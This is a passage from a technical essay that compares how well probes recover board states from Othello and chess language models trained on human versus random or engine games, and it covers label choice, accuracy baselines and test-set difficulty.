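The last column probably starts one layer later than the other two. Nanda and colleagues report elsewhere that, before the first layer, their probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time, so it couldn't identify the full contents of 90.9% of squares at that point. A one-layer shift makes little difference to the comparison, because the linear probe's accuracy is at most 75.0% with colour labels and at least 90.9% with relative ones.

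This is because the player to move alternates. If a white disc stays unflipped on D4 for three moves, it is "theirs" when Black is to move, "mine" when White is to move, and then "theirs" again, while its colour label stays "white". If the network stores "mine" and "theirs" as opposite directions in its activations, a colour probe has to output "white" for opposite activations on alternate moves.

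A linear probe can't do this, even if the activations also show whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, and white when they differ. In other words, its colour is the product m × t. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum,

a·m + b·t + c

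and answer "black" when the result is positive and "white" when it is negative. The two cases with a black disc require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0. The two cases with a white disc require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which gives c < 0. No weights can satisfy all four conditions.

A hidden layer needs only two units to solve the problem, because the sum ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Combining the owner of each disc with the player to move was probably the nonlinear probe's main contribution in the 2022 experiment. This step is the same for every square, and the probe did not need to trace the flips itself. With relative labels, the researcher does this step beforehand.

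Relative labels also suit the rules of the game. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour the opponent has, so a network that uses "mine" and "theirs" needs one rule instead of the two it would need with colours. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which fits this explanation.

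They also tested whether the model's predictions depend on the directions that the linear probe found. To change a disc's owner, they added the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations. The predicted legal moves then had an average of 0.10 errors per edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the earlier nonlinear method. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the edit. So the linear probe found directions that the random-games model uses. A high linear score doesn't guarantee this. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer Othello network also represents the board linearly, but its predictions don't depend on that representation.

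### The championship model with relative labels

The linear comparison of 2022 therefore used labels that were unsuitable for linear probes. About 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on 73.5% of squares. The best linear scores were 76.4% for the championship model and 79.6% for the random-games model. If both probes identified every empty square, they got the colour right for about 55% and 61% of discs, which is only slightly better than chance. The 3.2-point gap is thus poor evidence about which network tracks the flips better.

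The nonlinear comparison is less vulnerable, because a hidden layer can work out a disc's colour by combining its owner with whose turn it is. The championship model could still lose points if its activations showed the turn less clearly. Misreading the turn reverses the colour of every disc, which affects about 53% of squares, so the probe would have to misread it in about one more position in seven on the championship model than on the random-games model to produce the whole 7.7-point gap. That seems unlikely, since the number of moves played is usually enough to tell whose turn it is.

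A literature search found no test of the championship model with relative labels, though the search was not exhaustive. On the random-games model, the linear score with relative labels is slightly higher than the nonlinear score with colour labels. If the same held for the championship model, a linear probe would be right on a little over 90% of squares. A much lower score would suggest that the championship model stores the board in a form that is harder to read linearly. The existing results can't show whether it does.

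Such a test would need to handle forfeited turns carefully. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" by whether the move number is odd or even, which no longer matches the player to move after a forfeit. Forfeits must be too rare in random games to affect the results much, given the probe accuracy of 99.6%, but skilled players often try to leave their opponents without a move. On human games, it would be safer to use the rules to determine whose turn it is. The test would also need a new untrained-model baseline with relative labels, because the one Nanda and colleagues report is implausibly low.

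## How hard the test positions are: Othello measured against a baseline without flips

You can work out much of an Othello board from the list of moves without tracking flips. How much you can work out this way depends on the games, so two models tested on different games may be tested on boards of different difficulty. In an October 2026 preprint, Garg proposes a way to correct probe scores for this and applies it to the random-games Othello model.

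Garg is an independent researcher who worked alone, with coding agents helping on the analysis code, and reports checking their output. The new figures therefore need confirmation by others. They mostly agree with earlier work where the two overlap. For example, Garg's linear probe with colour labels classifies 74.5% of squares correctly, and Nanda and colleagues report at most 75.0%.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

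Garg's method places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that any predictor could reach from a chosen set of simple facts about the input, called O. The ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach from the full input, I. For a numerical target T,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the overall variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains for someone who knows O. Both reference points are values of R², the share of the variance that a prediction explains. The headroom is the distance between them, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

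U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe does only as well as the simple facts, and 1 when it recovers everything that the input determines. It is negative when the probe does worse than the simple facts.

Garg uses accuracy instead of R² for the contents of a square. The ceiling is then 100%, since the moves determine the board. The floor has to be estimated, so Garg fits several standard predictors to the simple facts and keeps the best one. A better predictor could raise the floor.

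### Three floors for Othello

Garg ran the released random-games model on 1,000 new random games and took eight positions from each. The three floors use increasingly detailed facts about the moves:

- Position: the move number and the location of the square.
- Recency: also whether one of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and how far the square is from the last move.
- Placement: also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago.

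The placement floor is a baseline that assigns each disc the color it had when placed. In the opening "C4, C3", Black's move flips the disc on D4, so the baseline gets that square wrong. White's reply flips the disc back, and the baseline is then right about the whole board. It makes no errors on discs that have flipped an even number of times, because they have returned to their original color.

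The table gives the baseline accuracies and the share of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy that each probe closes. The linear probe trained on colour labels classifies 74% of squares correctly, the nonlinear probe trained on colour labels 89%, and the linear probe trained on relative labels 99%.

| Floor | Colour labels: floor (%) | Linear probe, U | Nonlinear probe, U | Relative labels: floor (%) | Linear probe, U |
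|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 62 | 0.96 |
| Recency | 66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 66 | 0.96 |
| Placement | 80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 81 | 0.92 |

With colour labels, the linear probe does worse than the placement floor. The value of −0.30 overstates the gap because it compares a linear probe with a floor from a more flexible predictor. When Garg made both linear, the floor was 76.2% and U was −0.07. Garg also fitted linear probes to the placement facts alone and to the placement facts plus the model's activations. Adding the activations changed accuracy from 76.8% to 76.7% with colour labels and from 80.8% to 98.9% with relative labels. So a linear probe recovers almost all the information about flips with relative labels, but none with colour labels.

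The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably much too low. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes their scores as lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues report 98.7% for a nonlinear probe on the same network and labels, which would be 94% of the headroom above an 80% floor. *From States to Dynamics* reports 99.4% for a linear probe with relative labels, fitted on data from 20,000 games, which would be 97% of the headroom instead of 92%.

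The placement floor also helps interpret the original comparison. If Li and colleagues tested both models on random games, as seems likely, an 80% floor applies to both. The championship model's best nonlinear score of 90.6% is then 53% of the way from the floor to perfect accuracy, and the random-games model's 98.3% is 92% of the way. The best score on the untrained network is 74.6%, so a probe could beat that baseline by five points without showing that the model tracks any flips. The championship model scores above the floor, so it must track some of them.

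A predictor with simple rules about which discs are likely to flip would set a higher floor than the placement floor. For instance, it could use the fact that a disc in a corner can never flip. Garg notes that such a floor would lower U.

### A lower score can come from the test data

Garg tested the method on an artificial task where exact floors and ceilings can be calculated. Each example imitates a set of scientific studies that all estimate the same effect. Study i reports an estimate xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effect also varies between studies, with a hidden variance τ². A network receives the estimates and sampling variances and predicts the overall effect. To weight the studies well, it has to infer τ² from the spread of the estimates.

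The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision:

T = log Σ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The floor uses only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also uses the estimates. Without changing the network, Garg then changed the data so that the median share of variance due to sampling noise rose from 31% to 71%, which made τ² much harder to infer. The table gives averages for the largest network design over five training runs.

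| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the probe recovered about the same share of what the data allowed. The small rise in U is within the variation between runs. The lower score therefore isn't evidence that the representation got worse. The network's predictions did get worse, with an average squared error 12 times as high. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since even a predictor that knew τ² would have made larger errors on the shifted data.

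In this experiment the ceiling fell, which can't happen in Othello. A closer parallel to Othello is Garg's analysis of scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Probes for the same kind of target scored 0.81 on one set of human cells and 0.57 on another. The ceiling was 0.97 for both sets, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13. The probes therefore covered similar shares of the gap between floor and ceiling, 57% and 52%.

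With the ceiling fixed at 100%, a probe's score is

score = floor + U × (100% − floor)

In an invented example, two Othello models each close half the gap between their floor and 100%. The first is tested on games with an 80% floor and scores 90%, while the second is tested on games with a 70% floor and scores 85%. The first model is 5 points ahead on raw score, but after subtracting the floors, the second is ahead by 15 points to 10. Subtracting a baseline, including an untrained-model baseline, is therefore not enough to compare models when their baselines differ.

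If U stays the same, a change in the floor changes the score by

(1 − U) × change in the floor

The difficulty of the test positions matters most for models that track the board poorly. If the floor were 10 points lower, a model with a U of 0.53 would score about 4.7 points lower, while a model with a U of 0.92 would score less than one point lower.

A lower floor alone can't account for the Othello gap. Suppose Li and colleagues did test each model on its own kind of games, and that the championship model recovered 92% of the headroom, as the random-games model does. Even if placement gave no clue to disc colour in human games, a predictor that identified the empty squares and guessed the rest would be right on about 73.5% of squares. With that floor, the championship model would score almost 98%, far above the 90.6% that Li and colleagues found.

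The argument assumes that a model's U doesn't depend on the games, which may be false. Two collections can have the same floor while one requires longer chains of flips, which a network may get wrong more often. U corrects for what simple facts reveal about the board, but not for how hard the rest is to compute.

### What could differ between human and random games

Garg computed the Othello floors only on random games, and no equivalent floor for championship games is known. If the championship model's 90.6% came from human games, its share of the headroom, U, would be 0.62 with a 75% floor and 0.37 with an 85% floor.

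Several features of the games could move the floor or make the boards harder to compute.

In random games, the placement predictor gets the colour right for 64% of discs, compared with 50% for guessing. Skilled players often flip few discs in the opening and middle game to limit their opponents' moves, and they fight for corners, where discs can't be flipped. Both habits would make the predictor more accurate, but capturing long lines late in the game makes it less accurate, so the net effect is hard to predict.

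A collection with many short Othello games has a higher floor, because more of its positions come from early in the game, when the board is mostly empty. Even random collections can differ in how many short games they include. *From States to Dynamics* uses 990,623 random games that all last exactly 60 moves, which leaves out every game that ended early. It also reports that the probability of an illegal move climbs to 7.1% by move 58, but that probability is cumulative, so the rise isn't evidence that late positions are harder.

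Garg found that the top prediction of the model trained on random games was legal in 99.94% of positions overall, but in only 98.67% of positions after a forfeited turn, which the game record doesn't mark. The error rate after forfeits was over twenty times the overall rate. If skilled players force more forfeits than random ones, human games contain more of these harder positions.

Garg's floors don't use the full sequence of moves, so on human games they would leave out what a predictor can gain by memorising popular openings. A researcher could include that gain by adding a lookup table built from the probe's training games.

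The most useful missing number is how many discs in each position no longer have the colour they had when first placed on the board. A short program can count these from the game records alone, without a neural network or a fitted predictor, so anyone with the championship archives could compare championship games with random ones.

### Chess pieces that haven't moved

In chess, much of the floor comes from pieces still on their starting squares. Leaving aside castling and en passant captures, each move changes two squares. After five moves by each side, at most 20 squares differ from the starting position, so always guessing that position is right on at least 44 of the 64 squares, or 69%. Always guessing "empty" is right on only about 50% at that stage.

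Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, measured how much these pieces matter. They studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of several thousand. They then tried to reconstruct the board from those features and scored the result with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported pieces that are really there) with recall R (the share of real pieces that the method finds):

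F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They applied this to a chess model trained on human games. After the model's first layer, where linear probes find very little about the board, an autoencoder scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. Almost all of the 0.52 came from how far the game had progressed, which the network can get from a character's position in the game record.

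Leaving out both empty squares and pieces on their starting squares lowered a linear probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. This fits the pattern in the Othello formula, where easy squares raise a weak score a lot and a strong one only a little, although the formula itself applies to accuracy, not F1. The small drop shows that this probe didn't depend on easy squares, but leaving them out could lower a weaker model's score more.

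Karvonen and colleagues also fitted linear probes to an untrained network for several other facts about the position.

| Property | Trained model, F1 | Untrained model, F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The player can fork major pieces | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

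A fork is an attack on several pieces at once. The probe's score of 0.68 for forks is stronger evidence of what the model learned than its perfect score for castling, because castling rights can mostly be guessed from how far the game has gone.

### Squares or whole boards

Per-square scores can make a representation look more complete than it is. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the share of boards with no errors would be

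whole-board accuracy = (per-square accuracy)⁶⁴

A per-square accuracy of 99.2% then gives about 60% of whole boards correct. Garg's linear probe with relative labels has an unrounded accuracy of 98.6%, which gives about 41%. The 0.6-point difference per square becomes a 19-point difference per board. The best nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues reach 98.3% on the random-games model, which gives about 33%, and 90.6% on the championship model, which gives about 0.2%.

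Errors on different squares are unlikely to be independent in Othello, because one misjudged move can reverse a whole line of discs. An accuracy of 98.6% means an average of 0.9 wrong squares per board. If no board had more than one error, only about 10% of boards would be completely right. If errors always came in groups of four, about 78% would be. Both cases give the same per-square score, so researchers need to count correct boards directly.

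Whole-board accuracy is also hard to compare across models. It depends on the number of squares: at 98.6% per square, the same formula gives 64% for the 32 playable squares in checkers. It also depends on the stage of the game, since a late Othello position has more discs to get wrong. Two models can both score almost zero on this measure while differing clearly in per-square accuracy. Reporting both whole-board and per-square accuracy avoids relying on either one.

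### Matching and reweighting positions

When two sets of test positions differ in difficulty, a researcher can compare the models within groups of similar positions. Suppose model H was trained on human games and model R on random games, and each is tested on positions from the same kind of game it was trained on. A position is "easy" if at most a quarter of its discs have changed colour since they were placed, and "hard" otherwise.

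| Positions | Model H: share of test | Model H: accuracy | Model R: share of test | Model R: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 97% | 30% | 98% |
| Hard | 30% | 88% | 70% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 94.3% | 100% | 92.4% |

Model H has the higher overall score only because its test has a larger share of easy positions. Model R is more accurate on both easy and hard positions.

Reweighting gives both tests the same mix. If pₖ is the share of group k in the original test and qₖ its share in the chosen mix, each position in the group gets the weight qₖ/pₖ. For a mix of half easy and half hard positions, model H's easy positions get a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and its hard ones get 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. The adjusted scores are

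- model H: 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 88% = 92.5%
- model R: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 90% = 94.0%

Large weights make the result noisier, because a few positions then count for a lot. The effective number of positions is roughly (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each position. For model H, 1,000 test positions would be worth about 840. (Positions from the same game resemble one another, so the real number is lower still.)

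Matching achieves the same thing by choosing the positions in advance. *From States to Dynamics* calls the move number its strongest nuisance variable, so its experiment on single flips in the random-games model uses exactly 40 flips at each move number from 10 to 34. It also compares each move with another legal move from the same position that leaves the disc unflipped and doesn't affect any line through it. Getting these 1,000 flips required collecting 4,000, of which 3,194 had a suitable comparison.

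The same work has a case where reweighting would help. Only 10.78% of its random games, instead of 25%, start with one of Black's four possible first moves, because the file is in alphabetical order and stops at a size limit. Weighting those games by 25/10.78 (about 2.3) and the others by 75/89.22 (about 0.84) would correct this. The four openings are mirror images or rotations of one another, so the imbalance should barely affect average accuracy, but it could distort a comparison of individual squares.

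Grouping positions from human and random Othello games by move number alone would be too crude, since two positions after 30 moves can differ greatly in how many discs have flipped. It would be better to group them by both move number and the share of discs that have changed colour. The groups have to be the same for both models, and each one needs enough positions from both collections. Reweighting can't correct for boards that random play produces but people never reach.

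Raw scores are a better measure than U for groups with very little headroom. After one Othello move, a reader who ignores flips is wrong about one square in 64, so the headroom is 1.6 points and a half-point change in accuracy changes U by about 0.3.

Matching also can't make two kinds of games equally familiar to a model. Separating familiarity from difficulty requires testing both models on both kinds.

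## Chess-GPT: Lichess games against engine games

In the blog post on Chess-GPT, a set of chess models, Karvonen overstated the Othello result, writing that the approach "only worked" with random games and that the model trained on human games gave "poor results". A nonlinear probe got about nine in ten squares right on that model, which was trained on championship games. Karvonen still had good reason to worry about the difference between random and human games. If a world model forms only in training on random legal play, the finding may not carry over to other kinds of data, since nobody can generate useful computer code by picking at random from all valid programs.

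Karvonen suspected that the championship model had too few games to learn from. His blog post correctly gives the size of the random Othello set as 20 million games, but his paper gives 16 million. He may have confused it with his own collection of human chess games, which is that size. The paper also counts only the larger of the two archives of human Othello games. Neither error matters much for the argument, because the random set is more than 100 times as large as the human one whichever figures are used.

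The paper tests whether language models form robust world models only when they train on large synthetic datasets. One good model trained on human games is enough to answer that question. A controlled comparison would be needed to show whether models learn the board better from human or engine games, but that was not the paper's aim.

### The chess models and their training games

Karvonen downloaded 16 million games from Lichess, a free online chess platform, and trained two networks on them, one with 8 layers and one with 16. Karvonen also trained a 16-layer network on the 5 million Stockfish games. All three have 512 activations per layer, so doubling the layers doubles the number of weights, from 25 million to 50 million.

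The engine collection includes a small percentage of games between Stockfish and a program that moves at random, which Karvonen added in the hope of improving the model's ability. These games reach positions that purposeful players avoid, and predicting them may have trained the network to track the board more closely. Any advantage of the engine-trained model could come partly from these games.

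Every network processed about 60 billion characters in training, but the amount of distinct material differed. The Lichess games hold 6.5 billion characters, so the networks trained on them went through the full set about nine times. Karvonen puts his collections at 4 to 7 billion characters, so the engine-trained network went through its games between 9 and 15 times.

The same range implies that the engine games average at least 800 characters, while the Lichess games average about 400. A larger share of the engine-trained network's training data therefore came from late in the game, when few pieces are left.

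### Depth and training games each add 0.6 points

The table gives the accuracy of linear probes with relative labels, first from the blog post and then from the paper.

| Game model | Blog post (%) | Paper (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, Lichess games | 98.0 | 99.1 | +1.1 |
| 16 layers, Lichess games | 98.6 | 99.6 | +1.0 |
| 16 layers, engine games | 99.2 | not reported | |
| 8 layers, untrained | 70.8 | 75.0 | +4.2 |
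| 16 layers, untrained | 70.6 | 74.7 | +4.1 |

In the blog post, doubling the depth of the Lichess-trained model from 8 to 16 layers raises the probe's score by 0.6 points. Training the 16-layer model on engine games instead raises it by another 0.6. The probe gets 1.3 squares per board wrong on the 8-layer Lichess model, 0.9 on the 16-layer Lichess model and 0.5 on the engine-trained model.

The 8-layer Lichess model and the engine-trained model differ by 1.2 points, and half of that gap comes from depth. There is no score for an 8-layer model trained on engine games, so it is unclear whether engine games help a smaller network as much. Depth and the number of weights also rise together in these models. A wider 8-layer network with 50 million weights would show which of them matters, although its probe would have more activations to use.

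The blog post's main text says that a probe on Chess-GPT classified 99.2% of squares correctly over 10,000 games, but the post's table lists that score for the engine-trained model. For evidence about human games, the relevant figure is 98.6%, or the later 99.6%.

Karvonen reports one network of each kind, so some of the 0.6-point difference could also be due to chance in training. Scores for two Othello networks that different people trained on random games differed by about a point. Chess scores this close to 100% probably vary less, but nobody has measured by how much. The ranking reverses for the share of legal moves, which is 99.8% for the 16-layer Lichess model and 99.7% for the engine-trained one, but that difference is too small to support either ranking.

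### What changed between the blog post and the paper

The Lichess model scored 98.6% in the blog post and 99.6% in the paper. This difference of 1.0 points between two measurements of the same model is larger than the 0.6 points between the Lichess and engine models in the blog post, where the engine model scored 99.2%. Comparing the paper's Lichess score with the blog post's engine score would therefore wrongly put the Lichess model ahead.

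The Lichess model scores 99.6% in the new measurement, so the engine-trained model could lead by at most 0.4 points, less than the original gap of 0.6. If the engine-trained model still made 0.8 errors for every 1.4 on the Lichess model, as in the blog post, it would lead by less than 0.2 points.

The higher scores probably come from a change in the measurement rather than from better game models. The two Lichess models have the same legal-move rates in both texts, which suggests that Karvonen probed the same networks again. The scores of the untrained baselines also rose, by about four points, even though those networks hadn't learned anything.

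Both texts use relative labels. Karvonen gets them by training one group of probes only on positions where White is about to move, so the white pieces always belong to the player to move, and another group only on positions where Black is about to move. When a linear probe had to identify the colour of the pieces at every move, its accuracy was only 86%. The choice of labels can therefore change a chess probe's accuracy by 12 points, twenty times the difference between the Lichess and engine games.

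Sample size isn't a likely cause either. Karvonen says he reran some experiments with larger samples for the paper, but his example is the number of games played against Stockfish. Both texts report 10,000 test games for the board probes. A larger sample would also make the four scores more precise rather than raise them all.

Longer probe training may better explain why the 8-layer Lichess model's score rose by 1.1 points between the blog post and the paper. The paper's probes were trained on 10,000 games, with five passes through the data. An automatic check in Karvonen's public code repository, *chess_llm_interpretability*, uses 5,000 games and two passes. The expected score in that check is 98.1%, compared with 99.07% for the saved probe at the same layer, and this 0.97-point gap is close to the rise. The 98.1% figure is only approximate, because the check accepts deviations of up to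 3 points and, according to a comment in the code, the briefly trained probes have not converged.

The set of games may also have changed between the blog post and the paper. The *chess_llm_interpretability* code sorts the players in its filtered set of games into six equal groups by rating, and the skill probe has to tell the lowest group from the highest. The cut-offs are 1516 and 2029 in the blog post and 1550 and 2050 in the paper. This difference suggests different sets of games, although Karvonen may have rounded the numbers in the paper.

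Easier boards could explain only a small part of the rise on the trained models. If the untrained baseline of 70.6% serves as a rough floor, the 16-layer Lichess model recovered 95% of the headroom in the blog post:

(98.6 − 70.6) / (100 − 70.6) = 0.95

If the floor were the paper's baseline of 74.7% and the model closed the same share of the gap between that floor and 100%, it would score 98.8%, a gain of only 0.2 points. The other 0.8 points must come from a probe that decodes the trained network better or from a better choice of layer.

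### Which games tested the engine-trained model?

Neither text states which games were used to measure the engine-trained model's score of 99.2%. The code suggests they were engine games, like those the model was trained on. The scripts in *chess_llm_interpretability* use a setting called the dataset prefix in the file names of both the model and the games. With the prefix "lichess_", the program loads a model trained on Lichess games and also takes the probe's games from Lichess. When it tests a saved probe, it uses the prefix stored with that probe to load games from the matching collection.

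The code for skill probes also has a branch for the prefix "stockfish_", so Karvonen had at least planned to use a file of engine games. If he followed the same convention for the board probes, he tested the engine-trained model on engine games. But the program stores the model's name separately from the prefix, so a user could also test that model on Lichess games. The repository's main instructions explain only how to prepare Lichess games, which fits that possibility. Karvonen more likely used engine games to test the engine-trained model, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

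The two sets of test games may also have covered different stages of play. The current code discards Lichess games shorter than 365 characters, the median length, and cuts the rest to 365, which is about 33 turns. An older comment beside it describes games with a median length of 690 characters, cut at 680, or about 61 turns. That median doesn't fit the Lichess games, and the same comment appears in a notebook for games that involve Stockfish, so it probably described engine games.

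If so, the test on engine games included many endgames and the test on Lichess games almost none. Boards late in a game have more empty squares but fewer pieces on their starting squares, so the floor could be higher or lower for the engine games than for the Lichess games.

Easier boards alone could produce the 0.6-point gap only if they were much easier. A model that recovers 95% of the headroom above an untrained baseline scores 99.2% only if that baseline is about 83%, more than 12 points higher than the one in the blog post. Easier test games could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. An untrained baseline on engine games would measure how much, but the blog post has only one baseline for each depth.

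Karvonen has released the models and the data, so testing both 16-layer models on Lichess games and on engine games would take little work. According to the *chess_llm_interpretability* instructions, training probes on the 8-layer model takes about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

### Why a fixed layer misleads

The 8-layer Lichess model has its best board score at layer 6. The 16-layer model takes until layer 12 to reach a similar, slightly higher accuracy. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board state as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move, but he suggests in the blog post that the network computes many things in parallel.

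The next table shows how sharply the results change between layers of the 8-layer model. The probe scores are the approximate ones from short training. The last column gives the share of edits that worked in the paper's experiment on editing one layer at a time.

| Layer | Probe accuracy after short training (%) | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 47.6 |
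| 4 | 80.3 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 98.1 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 97.8 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 96.1 | 42.5 |

Moving from layer 5 to layer 6 raises the probe's score by almost 12 points. Comparing the two Lichess models at layer 6 would measure the smaller one at its best layer and the larger one well before its board representation becomes accurate. The smaller model would look much better, although its best score is lower.

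Probing at the same relative depth does not reliably find each model's best layer, because training games can shift that layer even between models of the same depth. The championship and random-games Othello models both have 8 layers, but their best nonlinear scores came at layers 4 and 7. Layers 6 of 8 and 12 of 16 are both three-quarters of the way through, but two networks are too few to establish a rule. The blog post lists layer 12 for both of its 16-layer chess models and reports no scores for the engine-trained model at other layers. If that model peaks elsewhere, its best score is higher than 99.2%.

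The blog post's text numbers layers from zero, as the program does, while the paper numbers them from one. The text therefore places the two Lichess models' accurate boards at layers 5 and 11, and the paper places them at 6 and 12. The blog post's table lists the 8-layer model's scores for layer 7. If the table also counts from zero, layer 7 is the last layer, where the briefly trained board probe scores 2 points lower than at its peak. The choice of layer could then explain part of the model's lower score in the blog post.

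The last layer would make sense for the skill probe, which works best at the end of the network. But the table in the blog post gives one layer for both the skill probe and the board probe, which will understate the accuracy of one of them. Karvonen thinks that the network estimates the players' skill while it computes the board and the possible moves, then uses the estimate in the last layers to pick a move.

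The deeper model's average advantage of 0.5 points over the shallower one comes largely from the opponent's pieces, according to the paper's scores for individual pieces at layers 6 and 12. The probe's F1 for the opponent's pawns rises from 0.980 in the shallower model to 0.997 in the deeper one, and it also rises for the opponent's rooks and bishops. For the player's own pawns, it falls slightly, from 0.997 to 0.994.

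### What the chess result adds about human games

Karvonen also tested whether the Lichess models use the board the probe finds. In each of 5,000 positions, he picked the piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

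Without the edit, only about 41% of the moves were legal on the changed board, mostly because the model tried to move the missing piece. With the edit, the share rose to 90.4% for the 8-layer model and 92.0% for the 16-layer one. The models clearly depend on the representation, although the edits had side effects, such as blurring the positions of other pawns. Li and colleagues reported no such figures for the Othello championship model, and Karvonen reports none for the engine-trained chess model.

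The Lichess models therefore answer the paper's question by showing that a network can form an accurate board representation from human games alone, and that its predictions depend on that representation. None of 100 sampled games played by the model matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so memorised games can't explain why it keeps playing legal moves.

A lack of data is a reasonable guess for why the championship model scored lower in Othello. At about 5.5 characters per move, the Lichess collection contains around 1.2 billion moves, as many as the random Othello set and roughly 170 times as many as the championship games. But Karvonen changed much more than the amount of data, so comparing the chess and Othello results can't isolate its effect.

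Chess is easier than Othello to track from game records. Most chess moves change two squares, while one Othello move can flip a long line of discs. Chess notation also names the piece that moves, marks captures with an "x" and numbers the turns. Because the chess models read one character at a time, they also run through all their layers several times for each move.

The players also differ in skill. The average rating in the Lichess games is 1,690, well below championship level. Weaker players make more mistakes and reach more varied positions, which may force a network to learn the rules in more detail. The label "human games", like "synthetic games", can therefore cover quite different datasets.

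The probes also differed, since Karvonen used linear probes with relative labels, while the Othello championship model's 90.6% comes from a nonlinear probe with colour labels. Each square has 13 possible states in chess and three in Othello, and the boards differ, so guessing would score differently in the two games. The difference between 90.6% in Othello and 99.6% in chess therefore doesn't measure how much better the chess model represents its board.

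The comparison with engine games can't test the explanation either. The engine-trained model scored slightly higher than the Lichess model despite training on fewer than a third as many games, but both collections were far larger than the championship archives, and more games may no longer help much at that size.

A direct test would be to train the 8-layer chess network on about 112,000 Lichess games, as many as the championship Othello model had, and leave everything else unchanged. If its board score fell by several points, the small number of championship games would be a plausible cause of the Othello gap. If it stayed near 99%, more likely causes would be Othello itself, how championship players choose moves, or the 2022 probes.

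## Changing the test games: Chess-GPT after random openings

A full comparison of human and random training games needs four scores, because each model must be tested on both kinds of game. The scores in this grid are invented.

| Model's training games | Probe accuracy on human games | Probe accuracy on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 98% | 88% |
| Random | 96% | 99% |

Own-data testing uses only the 98% and the 99%, so the models look nearly equal. Common testing on human games puts the model trained on human games ahead by 2 points, and common testing on random games puts it 11 points behind. The formula from the first section shows where the near-tie comes from:

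F(R, r) − F(H, h) = (99 − 88) + (88 − 98) = 11 − 10 = 1

On identical random boards, the model trained on human games scores 11 points lower than the model trained on synthetic games. It also scores 10 points lower on random games than on human ones, so the gap almost disappears when it is tested on human games and the other model is tested on random games.

Testing each model on games from its own dataset shows how well it follows the kind of game it will be used on. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) does this, taking its test games from the end of each Othello collection. To find out which model follows human games better, a researcher has to test both on human games. Random games are a better test of whether a model can apply the rules when human habits don't help predict the moves, though a model trained on random games has already been trained to do this.

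With all four scores, a researcher can try to separate familiarity from difficulty. Suppose each model gains the same number of points, f, on its own kind of games. Then

f = (98 + 99 − 88 − 96) / 2 = 6.5

Without this bonus, the model trained on random games leads by 4.5 points on either test, and random games are 3.5 points harder than human ones. But the two models may have different bonuses, and the grid determines only their sum, 13 points. The model trained on random games leads by 11 points if the whole sum belongs to the model trained on human games, but trails by 2 if the whole sum is its own. Reporting all four scores is therefore better than reporting a single adjusted one.

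Real legal-move rates show a similar pattern. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained one Othello model on uniformly random games and another on biased games, in which the program picked the legal move nearest a chosen corner 80% of the time. Each model predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time on the kind of games it was trained on. On the random games, the second model's rate fell to 98.6%, so it made seven times as many illegal moves as the first. Baldwin gives no rate for the first model on biased games, so one of the four combinations of model and test games is missing.

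### Retraining the probe or carrying it over

A researcher who changes the test games must also choose whether to fit a new probe on the new kind of games or reuse the probe fitted on the old kind. In the invented grid, the probe's games always match the test games. Suppose the 88% comes from a retrained probe, and the probe fitted on human games scores only 80% on random ones. Then the activations still contain board information worth 8 points of accuracy that the old probe misses.

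Retraining the probe on the new games shows how much of the board a probe can recover from them, while reusing the old probe tests whether the model still stores the board in the same form. With enough data, the retrained probe should do at least as well as the old one, since training could always produce the old weights.

A carried-over probe can also fail when the model's record of the board is correct. In one of Baldwin's edits, changing the disc on A1 also changed the model's record of the neighbouring square B2. He suggests that the probe may have used B2 as a clue to A1, because the two squares often match in the training games. In games from another source the squares may not match, and the probe then scores lower even if the model has recorded both correctly.

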